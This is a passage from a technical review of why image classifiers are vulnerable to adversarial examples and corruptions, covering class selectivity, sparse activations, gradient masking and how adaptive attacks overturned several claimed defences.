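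Crawford and colleagues also found attacks that exploit a weakness of one particular network and not a pattern in the data, which they called adversarial bugs. To identify them, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. They classed an attack as a bug if the copies' average output barely changed. Many of the smallest successful attacks on ordinary networks were bugs, while larger ones mostly used non-robust features. Bugs were also easy to disrupt. When they built attacks specifically to leave the copies unaffected, and then applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the network went back to the correct label in about 86% of cases. Ordinary PGD attacks kept their false label about 95% of the time under the same treatment.

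Superposition could produce both attacks that transfer between networks and attacks that do not. Attacks transfer when the data lead two networks to arrange their features in the same way, but hardly any do when the arrangements differ. Transfer alone therefore cannot show whether an attack exploits interference or non-robust features. Gorton and Lewis suggest, but have not tested, that the alterations in the mislabelled images contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves, so a new network can learn something real from them.

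The toy experiments separate the two explanations in one respect. Every input in the task of Stevinson and colleagues is true evidence for its class, so there are no brittle patterns to exploit, yet the vulnerability still appears when dimensions are scarce. This is hard to arrange with photographs. Ilyas and colleagues tried to build a dataset with the non-robust features removed, and ordinary training on it did give some robustness. However, when Crawford and colleagues reproduced this work, the resulting network correctly classified only 2.0% of attacked images at a perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that remain in the dataset. A defender of the superposition account could reply that cleaning the data does not stop a network from packing features together.

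Other explanations start from the shape of the region that a network assigns to each class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network confidently places in one class. Each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. For an ordinary network, the images confidently placed in a class had a participation ratio (effective number of dimensions) of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for the real photographs of that class. If each class region extends in nearly every direction, any image is close to every class. In a simple model with ellipsoidal regions, the squared distance from a random image to a region drops from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension grows to fill the space.

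Salvatore and colleagues predicted that networks with lower-dimensional class regions would be more robust, and found this across 18 networks. To measure the dimension, they started each sampled image as random noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and altered it until the network classified it with high confidence. If small alterations are enough, the samples keep nearly all the variation of the noise, and the high dimension may largely show only that almost any noise image is close to any class. Their account also doesn't explain what in the network's code gives the region its shape, so superposition could be one of the causes.

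Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how far real images lie from the boundary where a network's answer changes. For 100 correctly classified test images, they found the shortest change that altered the answer, then the shortest at right angles to it, and so on for at least 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary was also close in the directions between them. This contradicts the older idea that adversarial examples lie in small isolated pockets. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and made it flatter, and the training method mattered much more than the architecture or accuracy.

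Interference between classes in the final layer alone does not easily explain the number of directions. In a linear network with ten classes, only nine independent combinations of the inputs affect the differences between logits, so a search for successive shortest changes would find only about nine. If a deep network has 50 such directions, some must come from its earlier layers or from the curvature of its boundary. Gorton and Lewis suggest that interference builds up from layer to layer, which might explain the extra directions, but their toy networks have a single hidden layer and cannot test this.

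## Experiments that raise or lower the selectivity of single units

Researchers can calculate how much features overlap from the weights of a toy model, but they cannot do this for an image classifier because they do not know the directions of its features. They can instead measure and change the class selectivity of the classifier's units, which roughly indicates how concentrated the class information is.

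### Deleting units one at a time

The earliest experiments removed units from trained networks. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set one unit's activation to zero on every input and measured how much worse the network performed. If a network relies most on its selective units, deleting them should do the most harm. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from deleting it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so deleting selective units tended to do less harm than deleting the others.

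When Morcos and colleagues also deleted units cumulatively, networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels deteriorated faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks with the same architecture, the five that did best on new images withstood deletion better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation, a standard training step that rescales each unit's activations, made networks more resistant to deletion and lowered their selectivity. These results suggested that good networks depend little on single units, and that selective units might even harm performance.

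When a network has many classes, its average accuracy can hide a large loss in one of them. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place and deleted a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Deleting the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28% on average, while deleting five random units had almost no effect. A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much its deletion lowered overall accuracy, but a good predictor of the largest drop in any single class.

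The two sets of results are compatible, but neither settles whether selectivity helps a network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that deletion measures the effect of removing a unit from a network that learned to work with it. A network that had never developed selective units might have done just as well. Deletion can also miss vital information when several units carry it, because removing one of them does little harm. It differs from the failures at issue here because it silences one unit completely, whereas fog or an attack shifts many units at once, by amounts that depend on the earlier layers.

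### Selectivity as a setting

Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed selectivity during training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first part is the usual cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. In the second part, $\mu_{SI}$ is the network's mean selectivity index, averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. Averaging in this order keeps deep layers, which have more units, from dominating the mean. The mean excludes the output layer, whose units have to be selective.

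The sign of $\alpha$ sets the direction of the pressure on selectivity, and its magnitude sets the strength. With $\alpha = -1$, the loss increases by the mean selectivity, so training favours less selective units. With a positive $\alpha$, training favours more selective units. At $\alpha = 0$, the network trains as usual.

The networks needed much less selectivity than they normally learn. For ResNet18, a common 18-layer image network, trained on Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), setting $\alpha = -1$ reduced mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy on ordinary test images from 51.6% to 53.6%. At $\alpha = -3$, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the extra term. Accuracy fell only when $\alpha$ was more negative still. Lower selectivity did not improve the accuracy of ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, but removing about 95% of its selectivity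 reduced accuracy by only about two percentage points.

Raising selectivity significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy even at the smallest positive $\alpha$, and accuracy was about 25% at $\alpha = 5$. A unit can score high on the index if it is inactive on nearly all inputs, so inactivity might have caused the decline. But Leavitt and Morcos found that most units were still active on at least 80% of inputs at $\alpha = 0.7$, where accuracy had already dropped. These networks were therefore selective but not sparse in the sense of having few active units.

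Training a network to have less selective units could merely rotate its code, so that the same class signals lie along combinations of units. Two checks suggest that training did more than this. The first used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two layers in a way that rotation does not affect. By this measure, networks trained against selectivity differed more from ordinary networks than from one another. For the second, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the rotation of each layer that would make its axes as selective as possible. The highest selectivity they found fell as the pressure against selectivity increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. These layers, which are close to the output, may have kept most of their class-selective directions, with training only moving them off the individual units.

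### Accuracy on corrupted images

To study robustness, Leavitt and Morcos applied the same term to ResNet18 and ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet and to ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. They trained 5 to 20 copies of each network per setting, each from different random starting weights. On corrupted Tiny ImageNet images, lowering selectivity raised average accuracy from 13.5% to 17%. It helped on all 15 types of corruption with ResNet18, on 14 of 15 with ResNet50 and on 14 of 19 with ResNet20. Raising selectivity made networks more vulnerable to corruption.

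Lower selectivity also improves accuracy on clean Tiny ImageNet images, so part of the 3.5-point gain on corrupted images might have nothing to do with corruption. The clean improvement is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because clean accuracy rose by at most two points in the earlier experiments with ResNet18. If clean accuracy was similar here, the network kept about 26% of it under corruption at normal selectivity and about 32% at low selectivity. The improvement is consistent across types of corruption but modest, since the low-selectivity networks still misclassified five out of six corrupted images.

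Neither raising nor lowering selectivity changed the results on ImageNet-A, the set of difficult but unaltered photographs. The benefit of low selectivity may be limited to artificial damage, or these networks may get so few of the photographs right that a real difference would be hard to detect.

### Accuracy under attack

Under deliberate attacks, the order was reversed, and more selective networks kept more of their accuracy against both the single-step FGSM attack and the multi-step PGD attack. They did so even though raising selectivity lowers accuracy on clean inputs. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite order for the attacks, but it contradicts the abstract and the figures and is evidently a mistake.)

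The PGD attack was much weaker than its stated limit suggests. Leavitt and Morcos allowed each pixel to change by up to 16/255, or about 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, but each step moved a pixel by only 0.0001. The 40 steps listed in the appendix can therefore move a pixel by at most 0.004, or about one brightness level. Reaching the limit would take about 628 steps, all in the same direction. A random starting point would add distance, but not in a direction chosen to mislead the network. The text does not give the range of step counts used for the main PGD figure, so some attacks there may have gone further.

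The PGD result with 40 steps is therefore evidence about very small changes to an image. It does not show that selective networks would resist a competent attack at 16/255, because a network can be robust to very small changes and still fail under slightly larger ones. FGSM does use its whole allowance, but in one step along the gradient calculated at the original image, so it easily misses weaknesses that a repeated attack would find.

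Gradient masking by silent ReLU units could produce this pattern, because selective units are silent or nearly silent on many classes. Strong pressure for selectivity also left some units dead, meaning they responded to no ordinary image. But at moderate settings most units remained active on most inputs, which limits how much of the advantage silent units could explain.

Leavitt and Morcos tested for gradient masking by crafting adversarial examples on networks with ordinary selectivity and testing them on the networks with raised or lowered selectivity. Masked gradients offer no protection against these examples, because crafting them does not require the target network's gradients. The more selective networks still did better than the less selective ones, at least when the perturbations were strong, and Leavitt and Morcos conclude that masking does not fully account for the difference.

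The check is useful but incomplete, because an attack made on one network fools another only to the extent that both are sensitive to the same changes. If raising selectivity makes a network less like an ordinary one than lowering it does, the selective network will resist transferred attacks for that reason alone. Raising selectivity damages clean accuracy far sooner than lowering it does, so the two kinds of modified network may well differ from the ordinary one by different amounts. A transferred attack is also weaker than one tailored to the target, so resisting it is little evidence of worst-case robustness. A proper test would run PGD with larger steps until more steps made no difference, restart it from several random points, and add an attack that needs no gradient.

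The finding that lower selectivity helps against corruption is fairly secure for these networks, because the corrupted images are fixed in advance and the test does not depend on a search that could fall short. Attacks do depend on such a search, so the finding that higher selectivity helps against them is provisional.

### Training for robustness and measuring selectivity

If selectivity affects robustness, training for robustness might also change selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos tested this with two established methods. AugMix, which makes networks more robust to corruption by blending several randomly distorted versions of each training image, lowered selectivity. Adversarial training with PGD, which makes networks more resistant to attack, raised it. Both changes are consistent with the trade-off.

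The second result supports the adversarial half of the case without relying on a comparison of two networks under a weak attack. It also has a parallel in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, where adversarial training made features share fewer dimensions. However, a training method changes many things about a network at once, so AugMix could produce robustness in some other way and lower selectivity only as a side effect. To show that lower selectivity causes the robustness, an experimenter would have to train with AugMix while using the extra term to hold selectivity at its usual level, and see whether the gain disappeared.

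### Proposed mechanisms

Part of the explanation that Leavitt and Morcos explore concerns the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that gives the change in each output for a tiny change in each pixel. If $J$ is the Jacobian at an image and $\delta$ is a small change to the image, the outputs change by approximately $J\delta$. When the Jacobian is small, a small $\delta$ changes the outputs only a little, which would explain resistance to attacks that stay close to the original image. But doubling all of a network's logits doubles both its Jacobian and the gaps between the classes, so the same attacks succeed as before. The relevant measure is therefore the size of the Jacobian relative to those gaps, and even this applies only very close to the image.

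Leavitt and Morcos also used the gradient of each hidden unit to measure how sensitive it was to the pixels. These gradients varied more across images and units in selective networks, while in unselective networks more units responded to input changes on more of the images. They infer that low selectivity gives an attacker more units to push at the same time with a carefully chosen change.

Leavitt and Morcos also used the 95% rule to measure the dimension of the differences between each layer's activations on the clean and altered images. These differences had a higher dimension in less selective networks for both corruptions and attacks, and the increase was notably larger for attacks. In the early layers, the activations themselves also occupied more dimensions when selectivity was low.

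This alone cannot explain the trade-off, because low selectivity raised the dimension of both kinds of disturbance but helped against only one. The difference may arise because random shifts partly cancel while coordinated ones add up, so only an attacker gains from having more directions available. This explanation fits the measurements, but nobody has tested it on these networks.

Some of the gap between attacks and corruptions should appear whatever the network's code. An attack computes a new pattern for every image, while fog or blur changes all images in much the same way, so the changes caused by attacks should vary in more directions. Dimension, gradients and selectivity also all moved together, so the experiments cannot show which of them matters for robustness. Studies that limit the rank of a layer change its dimension directly and are better suited to separating the three.

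### Later evidence

Later authors have mostly cited the trade-off without repeating the experiment. For example, the review *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) presents both halves of the trade-off as findings, though it says only that enforcing selectivity "can" improve robustness to gradient-based attacks. No replication with stronger attacks seems to have appeared.

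The closest follow-up concerns clean accuracy at a larger scale. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ResNet50 on the full ImageNet and noted that the robustness experiments had not gone beyond Tiny ImageNet. They found that selectivity rises sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training data). It then falls within a few epochs in the early and middle layers and stays high only near the output. Deleting selective units did more harm in the first epochs than later.

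When Ranadive and colleagues suppressed selectivity from the start of training, the final network was significantly less accurate. When they began at epoch 5, final accuracy was about the same as without suppression. They suggest that early in training, when the network behaves almost like a linear one, selective units in the lower layers serve as crude shortcuts that the upper layers can use directly.

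This complicates the earlier results. Suppressing selectivity from the start of training improved ResNet18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet but reduced ResNet50's on ImageNet, so whether it helps or hurts on clean images depends on the scale or the architecture. Its effect on robustness may depend on them too. The robustness experiments also used networks trained with the extra term, so their behaviour may partly reflect how the term changed early training, and not only the code they ended up with. Varying when the term is introduced and then measuring robustness would separate these two influences.

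A theoretical result indirectly supports the idea that selective units are fragile when the data change. In *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), each input contains core features, which determine its class, and background features, which are unrelated to the class. If a ReLU unit responds to class A and is silent on class B, each image of class A pulls the unit's weights towards everything in that image, including the background. In a linear unit, images of class B would pull the other way and cancel the background part. Those images don't change the ReLU unit's weights because the unit is silent on them, so it learns the background features along with the core ones.

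Suppose such a unit adds the strengths of a core feature and a background feature. With a core of 0.5 and a background of 0.4, it responds at 0.9. If the background changes to −0.6 in new data, the sum is −0.1 and the unit outputs zero, although the core feature has not changed. Zhang and colleagues prove that two-layer ReLU networks can fail in this way even when the core features are enough to classify every input correctly, and that linear networks do not. Their proof concerns a shift in the background, not noise or blur, so it supports the result on corrupted images only by analogy. From the proof, one would also expect some effect on photographs with unusual backgrounds, but there was none on ImageNet-A.

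Some research that links "selective" neurons to adversarial robustness uses the word to describe the shape of a unit's response, not its preference for a class. *Bio-inspired Min-Nets Improve the Performance and Robustness of Deep Networks* (2022) calls a neuron hyperselective if adding something at right angles to its ideal input lowers its response. Such an addition doesn't affect an ordinary ReLU unit, but it can lower the response of a unit that outputs the smaller of two filter responses. For example, a unit with filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) responds to the input (0.7, 0.7) at 0.7, but adding (0.1, −0.1) to the input lowers the response to 0.6. The paper argues that such a unit is harder to activate with adversarial changes. However, the same property makes it easier for those changes to reduce the unit's response.

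The most recent related work, *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), adds noise to activations without manipulating selectivity. It measures how altered images shift a network's activations relative to clean ones, and gives the noise the same correlations as those shifts. This noise generally improved robustness. Noise modelled on one kind of natural alteration helped little against other kinds, while noise modelled on one adversarial attack could also help against other attacks. Natural and adversarial changes therefore seem to disturb a network's code in different ways, as Leavitt and Morcos had found from the dimension of the shifts. But the transfer between attacks suggests that they have some directions in common, even though they are tailored to each image.

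## Experiments that force most units to stay silent

When Leavitt and Morcos made units more selective, most units still responded to most images. Other researchers have changed sparsity in its more common sense, by letting only a few units respond to each input.

Silencing most units may make a network more robust because a ReLU unit whose summed input is well below zero stays silent under a small disturbance and passes none of it on. Suppose 1,000 units feed a readout with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker can shift each unit's summed input by 0.01 in the more harmful direction. If all the units are active, the readout shifts by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. If only 50 are active and the others' summed inputs are more than 0.01 below zero, it shifts by 0.05. But the 50 units must now produce the readout that 1,000 produced, and if they need weights 20 times as large for this, the shift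 is 1 again.

*Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) proves a version of the threshold argument for networks with several layers, showing that a set of silent units in each layer stays silent if a disturbance is small enough. In *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora derive a robustness certificate for a sparse encoder followed by a linear classifier. A certificate rules out every attack within its limit, including untested ones.

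Silencing units may also seem to help only because it masks the gradient. When a small change to the image changes which units are active, the output can jump in a way that the gradient does not predict. This masking is worst when the set of active units keeps changing, so for real protection the set should stay the same under small changes to the image.

### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, proposed a method that developers can add to a trained network without retraining it. In each layer, it gives unit $j$ a share $p_j$ of the layer's total activity, $|h_j|$ divided by the sum of all the absolute activations. It then draws units at random $r$ times according to these shares, and a unit can be drawn more than once. Units that never come up are set to zero. The activation of every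 other unit is divided by the probability of its being drawn at least once:

$$q_j = 1 - (1 - p_j)^r$$

This division keeps each activation's average over many draws equal to its original value. In the main version, $r$ equals the number of units in the layer. In a layer of 100 units, a unit with 5% of the total activity survives more than 99% of the time, and a unit with 0.1% survives about 10% of the time. The network averages its output over several random passes.

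Dhillon and colleagues tested a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 4 brightness levels per pixel. A gradient attack of only four steps lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 89.8% to 31.0%, but the pruned network's only from 83.3% to 76.7%. When they made the adversarial examples on the ordinary network instead, the pruned network's accuracy fell to 50.8%. An attack that ignored the defence therefore did more harm than one aimed at it, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues attributed this to the computation and noise involved in attacking a random network.

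Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step and reported accuracies of 9% at a limit of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. However, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that Athalye and colleagues had re-implemented the defence incorrectly. The faulty version did not average the output over several passes, and it needed twice the prescribed number of draws to reach normal accuracy on clean images. Against the correct version, the attack forced a chosen wrong label less than half the time, even with more than 10,000 steps.

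Adversarial examples made on the ordinary network succeeded more often, 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini therefore took outputs from the pruned network but gradients from the ordinary one. This reduced accuracy to 0.1% at a limit of 0.031, about twice the limit used for the original 76.7%.

The sampling rule may explain why the ordinary network's gradient is the better guide. Pruning leaves each activation's average unchanged, so the ordinary network approximates the average behaviour of the pruned one. In a single pass, a weak unit is kept with a probability roughly proportional to its activation, and its value after the division is nearly the same whenever it is kept. For example, if the total activity is 100 and there are 100 draws, raising a unit's activation from 0.01 to 0.02 makes it twice as likely to be kept, but its value when kept stays at about 1. A gradient computed only from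 the kept values misses most of the effect of this change.

### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to break the gradient on purpose. They replaced ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a whole layer and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

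Suppose k is 2 and a layer produces (3, 2, 1.99, 0.5). The function keeps the two largest values and returns (3, 2, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 2.01, it returns (3, 0, 2.01, 0). The output of a later unit with weights (1, 1, −1, 0) then drops from 5 to 0.99, while with ReLU it would have moved only from 3.01 to 2.99. The gradient computed before the swap does not predict this drop, because the third unit is silent at that point and contributes nothing to the gradient.

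Xiao and colleagues prove that as a layer with random weights gets wider, a smaller change to the input is enough to alter the set of winners. The threshold argument depends on the opposite. The networks can still be trained because each adjustment to the weights changes the winners on only a few training images, so the jumps have little effect on the total error.

The best results came from keeping a tenth of each layer's units active. The table gives the percent accuracy of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to about 8 brightness levels per pixel. The last column comes from a re-test by Tramèr and colleagues.

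| Training | Activation function | Clean images | Original attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Ordinary | k-winners-take-all | 89.3 | 13.1 | 0 |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5 | 43.6 | not tested |
| Adversarial | k-winners-take-all | 78.9 | 50.7 | 0.16 |

Xiao and colleagues had looked for signs of masking by attacking the networks with adversarial examples from other networks. They found these less harmful than gradient attacks and took this as reassuring. But transferred attacks are often weak, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also criticises this test as not adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of less than about 50% accuracy under attack.

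When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40, the error fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. Plotting the error near an image showed that this happened because the error stayed roughly constant between sudden jumps, each caused by a minute change to the image. So they averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around the image, at distances similar in scale to the permitted change. Taking 100 steps in these averaged directions defeated both networks almost completely.

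The adversarially trained network was much less robust than it would have been with ReLU. Athalye and colleagues list a standard adversarially trained network at 47% for the same dataset and limit. Adversarial training works only if the attack used in training finds real weaknesses, and the broken gradients kept the attack from finding them. Sparsity itself may not be the cause, since a rule that silenced units without such jumps would interfere less with training.

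### Front ends with lateral competition

In sparse coding, the number of active units is not fixed in advance but results from competition between them. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, used it as the first layer of an image classifier. Each unit $k$ has a pattern $\Phi_k$, and the layer looks for activations $a$ that reconstruct the image $s$ accurately with little total activity:

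$$\min_a \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|s - \Phi a\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

A sparse autoencoder has a similar objective but computes its code in one pass. Here the units settle on a code over many small steps, by what is known as a locally competitive algorithm. Each unit has an internal state $u_k$ that follows

$$\tau \frac{du_k}{dt} = \Phi_k \cdot s - \sum_{n \neq k} (\Phi_k \cdot \Phi_n)\, a_n - u_k$$

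where $\tau$ sets the speed. The first term is the match between the unit's pattern and the image. The sum is the inhibition from other active units, which is stronger the more their patterns overlap with this one. The unit's output $a_k$ is the amount by which $u_k$ exceeds the threshold $\lambda$, or zero if it does not.

Suppose two units have the patterns (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the threshold is 0.1 and the image is (1, 0). The matches are 1 and 0.8, so without competition the outputs would be 0.9 and 0.7. With competition, unit 1 settles at 0.9 and inhibits unit 2 by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This leaves unit 2 with 0.08, below the threshold, so it falls silent.

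Paiton and colleagues argue that competition makes a unit harder for irrelevant changes to activate. An ordinary unit's response depends only on how well the image matches its pattern, so changes at right angles to that pattern don't affect it. In a competitive layer, such a change often excites a competing unit and lowers the first unit's response. To raise the response, an attacker has to push the image towards the unit's own pattern, so the attacked image should look more like the class it imitates. On handwritten digits, a 1 attacked to pass for a 3 did come to resemble a 3, but the effect was unclear on CIFAR-10.

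The same competition between similar patterns can amplify a disturbance and help an attacker who wants to lower a response. In the two-unit example, changing the image to (1, 0.3) leaves the first unit at 0.9 without competition, but with competition its output falls to about 0.54 while the second unit's rises to 0.44. The code as a whole moves by 0.57, nearly twice the change to the image, compared with 0.18 without competition.

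Paiton and colleagues compared classifiers with and without the competitive layer, matching the number of trainable weights and, as closely as they could, accuracy and confidence. A gradient attack changed each image until the classifier gave a random wrong label with 90% confidence. In all but one of the two-layer comparisons, the network with competition required a larger average change. The advantage was smaller on greyscale CIFAR-10 and with deeper classifiers. These results measure how far one attack had to move an image, but a smaller change may have been enough, since jagged or misleading gradients can lengthen the attack's path.

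*LCANets* (2022) put such layers at the front of convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, and attacked them with full knowledge of the sparse layer. Teti notes in the slides for *LCANets* that earlier attacks on sparse-coding front ends had used little or no such knowledge. The hybrid networks had competitive accuracy on clean inputs, did significantly better than standard networks on corrupted images and were reasonably robust to an attack that uses no gradients. But PGD with full knowledge of the network largely defeated them, and *LCANets* concludes that sparse coding layers are "not very robust to white-box attacks", contrary to earlier hypotheses.

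Combining the front end with adversarial training increased robustness to both corruption and attack. This result needs re-testing with adaptive attacks, because Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations are weaker than adversarial training alone. *LCANets++* (2023) extends the approach to several sparse layers in audio classifiers and reports fewer errors on perturbed and attacked inputs, but the re-test is still needed.

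### Claims that remain open

One defence with silent units has a much higher claimed accuracy. *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues, 2021) divides each layer into small blocks and lets only one unit per block produce a non-zero output. The network picks this unit at random, with probabilities that depend on the input. *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (2021) combines this method with adversarial training and reports 82.60% accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a standard suite of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients (*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, 2025).

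The developers of the defence also ran AutoAttack with gradients averaged over the network's random choices. This is a stronger test than most of the original tests of sparse defences, but the averaging has a gap. If $p_r(x)$ is the probability of a set of winners $r$ on input $x$ and $f_r(x)$ is the resulting output, the gradient of the average output is

$$\nabla_x \sum_r p_r(x) f_r(x) = \sum_r p_r(x) \nabla_x f_r(x) + \sum_r f_r(x) \nabla_x p_r(x)$$

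Averaging the gradients of individual passes gives the first sum but omits the second, which describes how a change to the image alters the chances of winning. An adaptive attack should include both. No outside team seems to have re-tested the claim, and until one does, 82.60% is weak evidence that sparsity improves robustness. The network also combines silent units with randomness and adversarial training, so even a confirmed result would not show which of the three was responsible.

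There also seems to be no test from 2025 or 2026 of plain k-winners-take-all networks under AutoAttack. The closest recent evidence concerns spiking networks, whose units send brief all-or-nothing pulses and are silent in between. A pulse has no usable gradient, so researchers train and attack these networks with a smooth substitute. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that reusing the training substitute in the attack can give "a false sense of security", and instead tries several substitutes until one succeeds. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) also found masked gradients in its networks and had to build a different attack.

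*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) interprets sparse gradients more favourably. If only a few pixels affect the output, an attacker has fewer small effects to add up, so a crafted change has less advantage over random noise. The paper also finds that more robust networks are less accurate on clean images. It checks the size of the gradients for signs of masking, but a gradient can be sparse at one image while many more pixels matter a short distance away, so gradient size alone cannot show whether masking is present. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that inserting sparser autoencoders into language models makes them more resistant to transferred attacks, but these are again a weak test.

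### Sparsity that training produces by itself

In many networks, most units stay silent without any rule forcing them to. Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, studied transformers, the architecture of most language models and many image models. Each transformer layer contains a block that expands its input into many units, applies a function such as ReLU and compresses the result. In T5-Base, a language model, about half of these units were active before training and on average about 3% afterwards. In ViT-B/16, an image model that they trained with ReLU, 6.3% were active after training. Larger models had a smaller share of active units.

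Every unit in the first layer of a trained T5 responded to some of the text, so none were dead, but about 93.5% responded to less than a tenth of it. Meaningful data cannot fully explain the sparsity. When Li and colleagues trained an image model on random labels or random pixels, fewer than 10% of the units in each layer were active. With an endless supply of random images and labels, the middle layers became denser, with nearly 10% to 20% of their units active, still far below the initial 50%.

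They suggest that the early steps of training are responsible. Suppose a network's output is $\sum_j a_j v_j$, where the $a_j$ are activations and the $v_j$ are independent random output weights with mean zero. The derivative of half the squared error with respect to a positive activation $a_i$ is $v_i \cdot (\sum_j a_j v_j - y)$, where $y$ is the target. Its average over the random weights is $a_i$ times the average squared length of $v_i$, which is positive, so training tends to lower the activation. The calculation holds only at the start because the weights soon depend on the targets.

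Li and colleagues then made an image transformer sparser still, keeping only the 128 largest of 3,072 activations for each image patch, or about 4%. They trained it on the 1,000-class ImageNet, in some runs with part of the labels replaced by random ones. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Test | Ordinary transformer | Top-128 transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 74.85 | 74.83 |
| 40% of training labels random | 59.44 | 62.13 |
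| 80% of training labels random | 25.35 | 30.80 |
| Gaussian noise in test images | 39.54 | 42.29 |
| Impulse noise in test images | 37.37 | 40.07 |
| Shot noise in test images | 38.56 | 40.68 |

Accuracy on clean images was practically the same, so it cannot explain the gains of two to three points on noisy ones. But all three corruptions are noise in individual pixels, so the results do not extend to blur or fog. When 80% of the labels were random, the ordinary transformer began to memorise them after about 45,000 steps and got worse on new images, while the Top-128 version kept improving. The Top-128 network was also slightly better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 7.48% instead of 8.42%.

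In Leavitt and Morcos's experiments, lower class selectivity had also made networks more robust to corruption. The two findings are compatible because sparse activity and class selectivity are different properties, but they mean that "sparse codes are fragile under corruption" is too broad.

Keeping the 128 largest activations is essentially the same operation as k-winners-take-all, which failed completely under attack. Its jumps may be smaller here, because the jump when one unit replaces another among the 128 depends on the smallest activation kept, which may be close to zero in a network that is already mostly silent. Li and colleagues did not report a test against adversarial examples, so their results support only robustness to noise.

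### Flat minima and hidden features

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, propose a different cause, which could act throughout training. A minimum of the training error is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the error, and the usual training methods tend to favour such minima. Suppose a layer computes $Kx + b$ from its input $x$ and then applies ReLU. If $g$ is the gradient of the error with respect to $Kx + b$, the gradient with respect to the weights $K$ is $g x^{\top}$, and its squared size is

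$$\|g x^{\top}\|^2 = \|g\|^2 \, \|x\|^2$$

For a well-trained model, flatness roughly means that this quantity is small on average. Many transformers rescale $x$ before this step, which limits how far training can shrink $x$, so training has to shrink $g$ instead. Silencing ReLU units is one way to do this, because a silent unit's entry in $g$ is exactly zero. A small $g$ also means that small changes to the layer's input have little effect on the error. Peng and colleagues call this robustness to changes in the network's hidden features implicit adversarial robustness.

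Training could also make the network flat in other ways, for example by shrinking certain weight matrices. Peng and colleagues argue against this by pointing out that weights tend to grow during training. They also found that the non-zero singular values of the relevant matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, stay within a limited range. This makes it difficult for the gradient to avoid the directions that matter.

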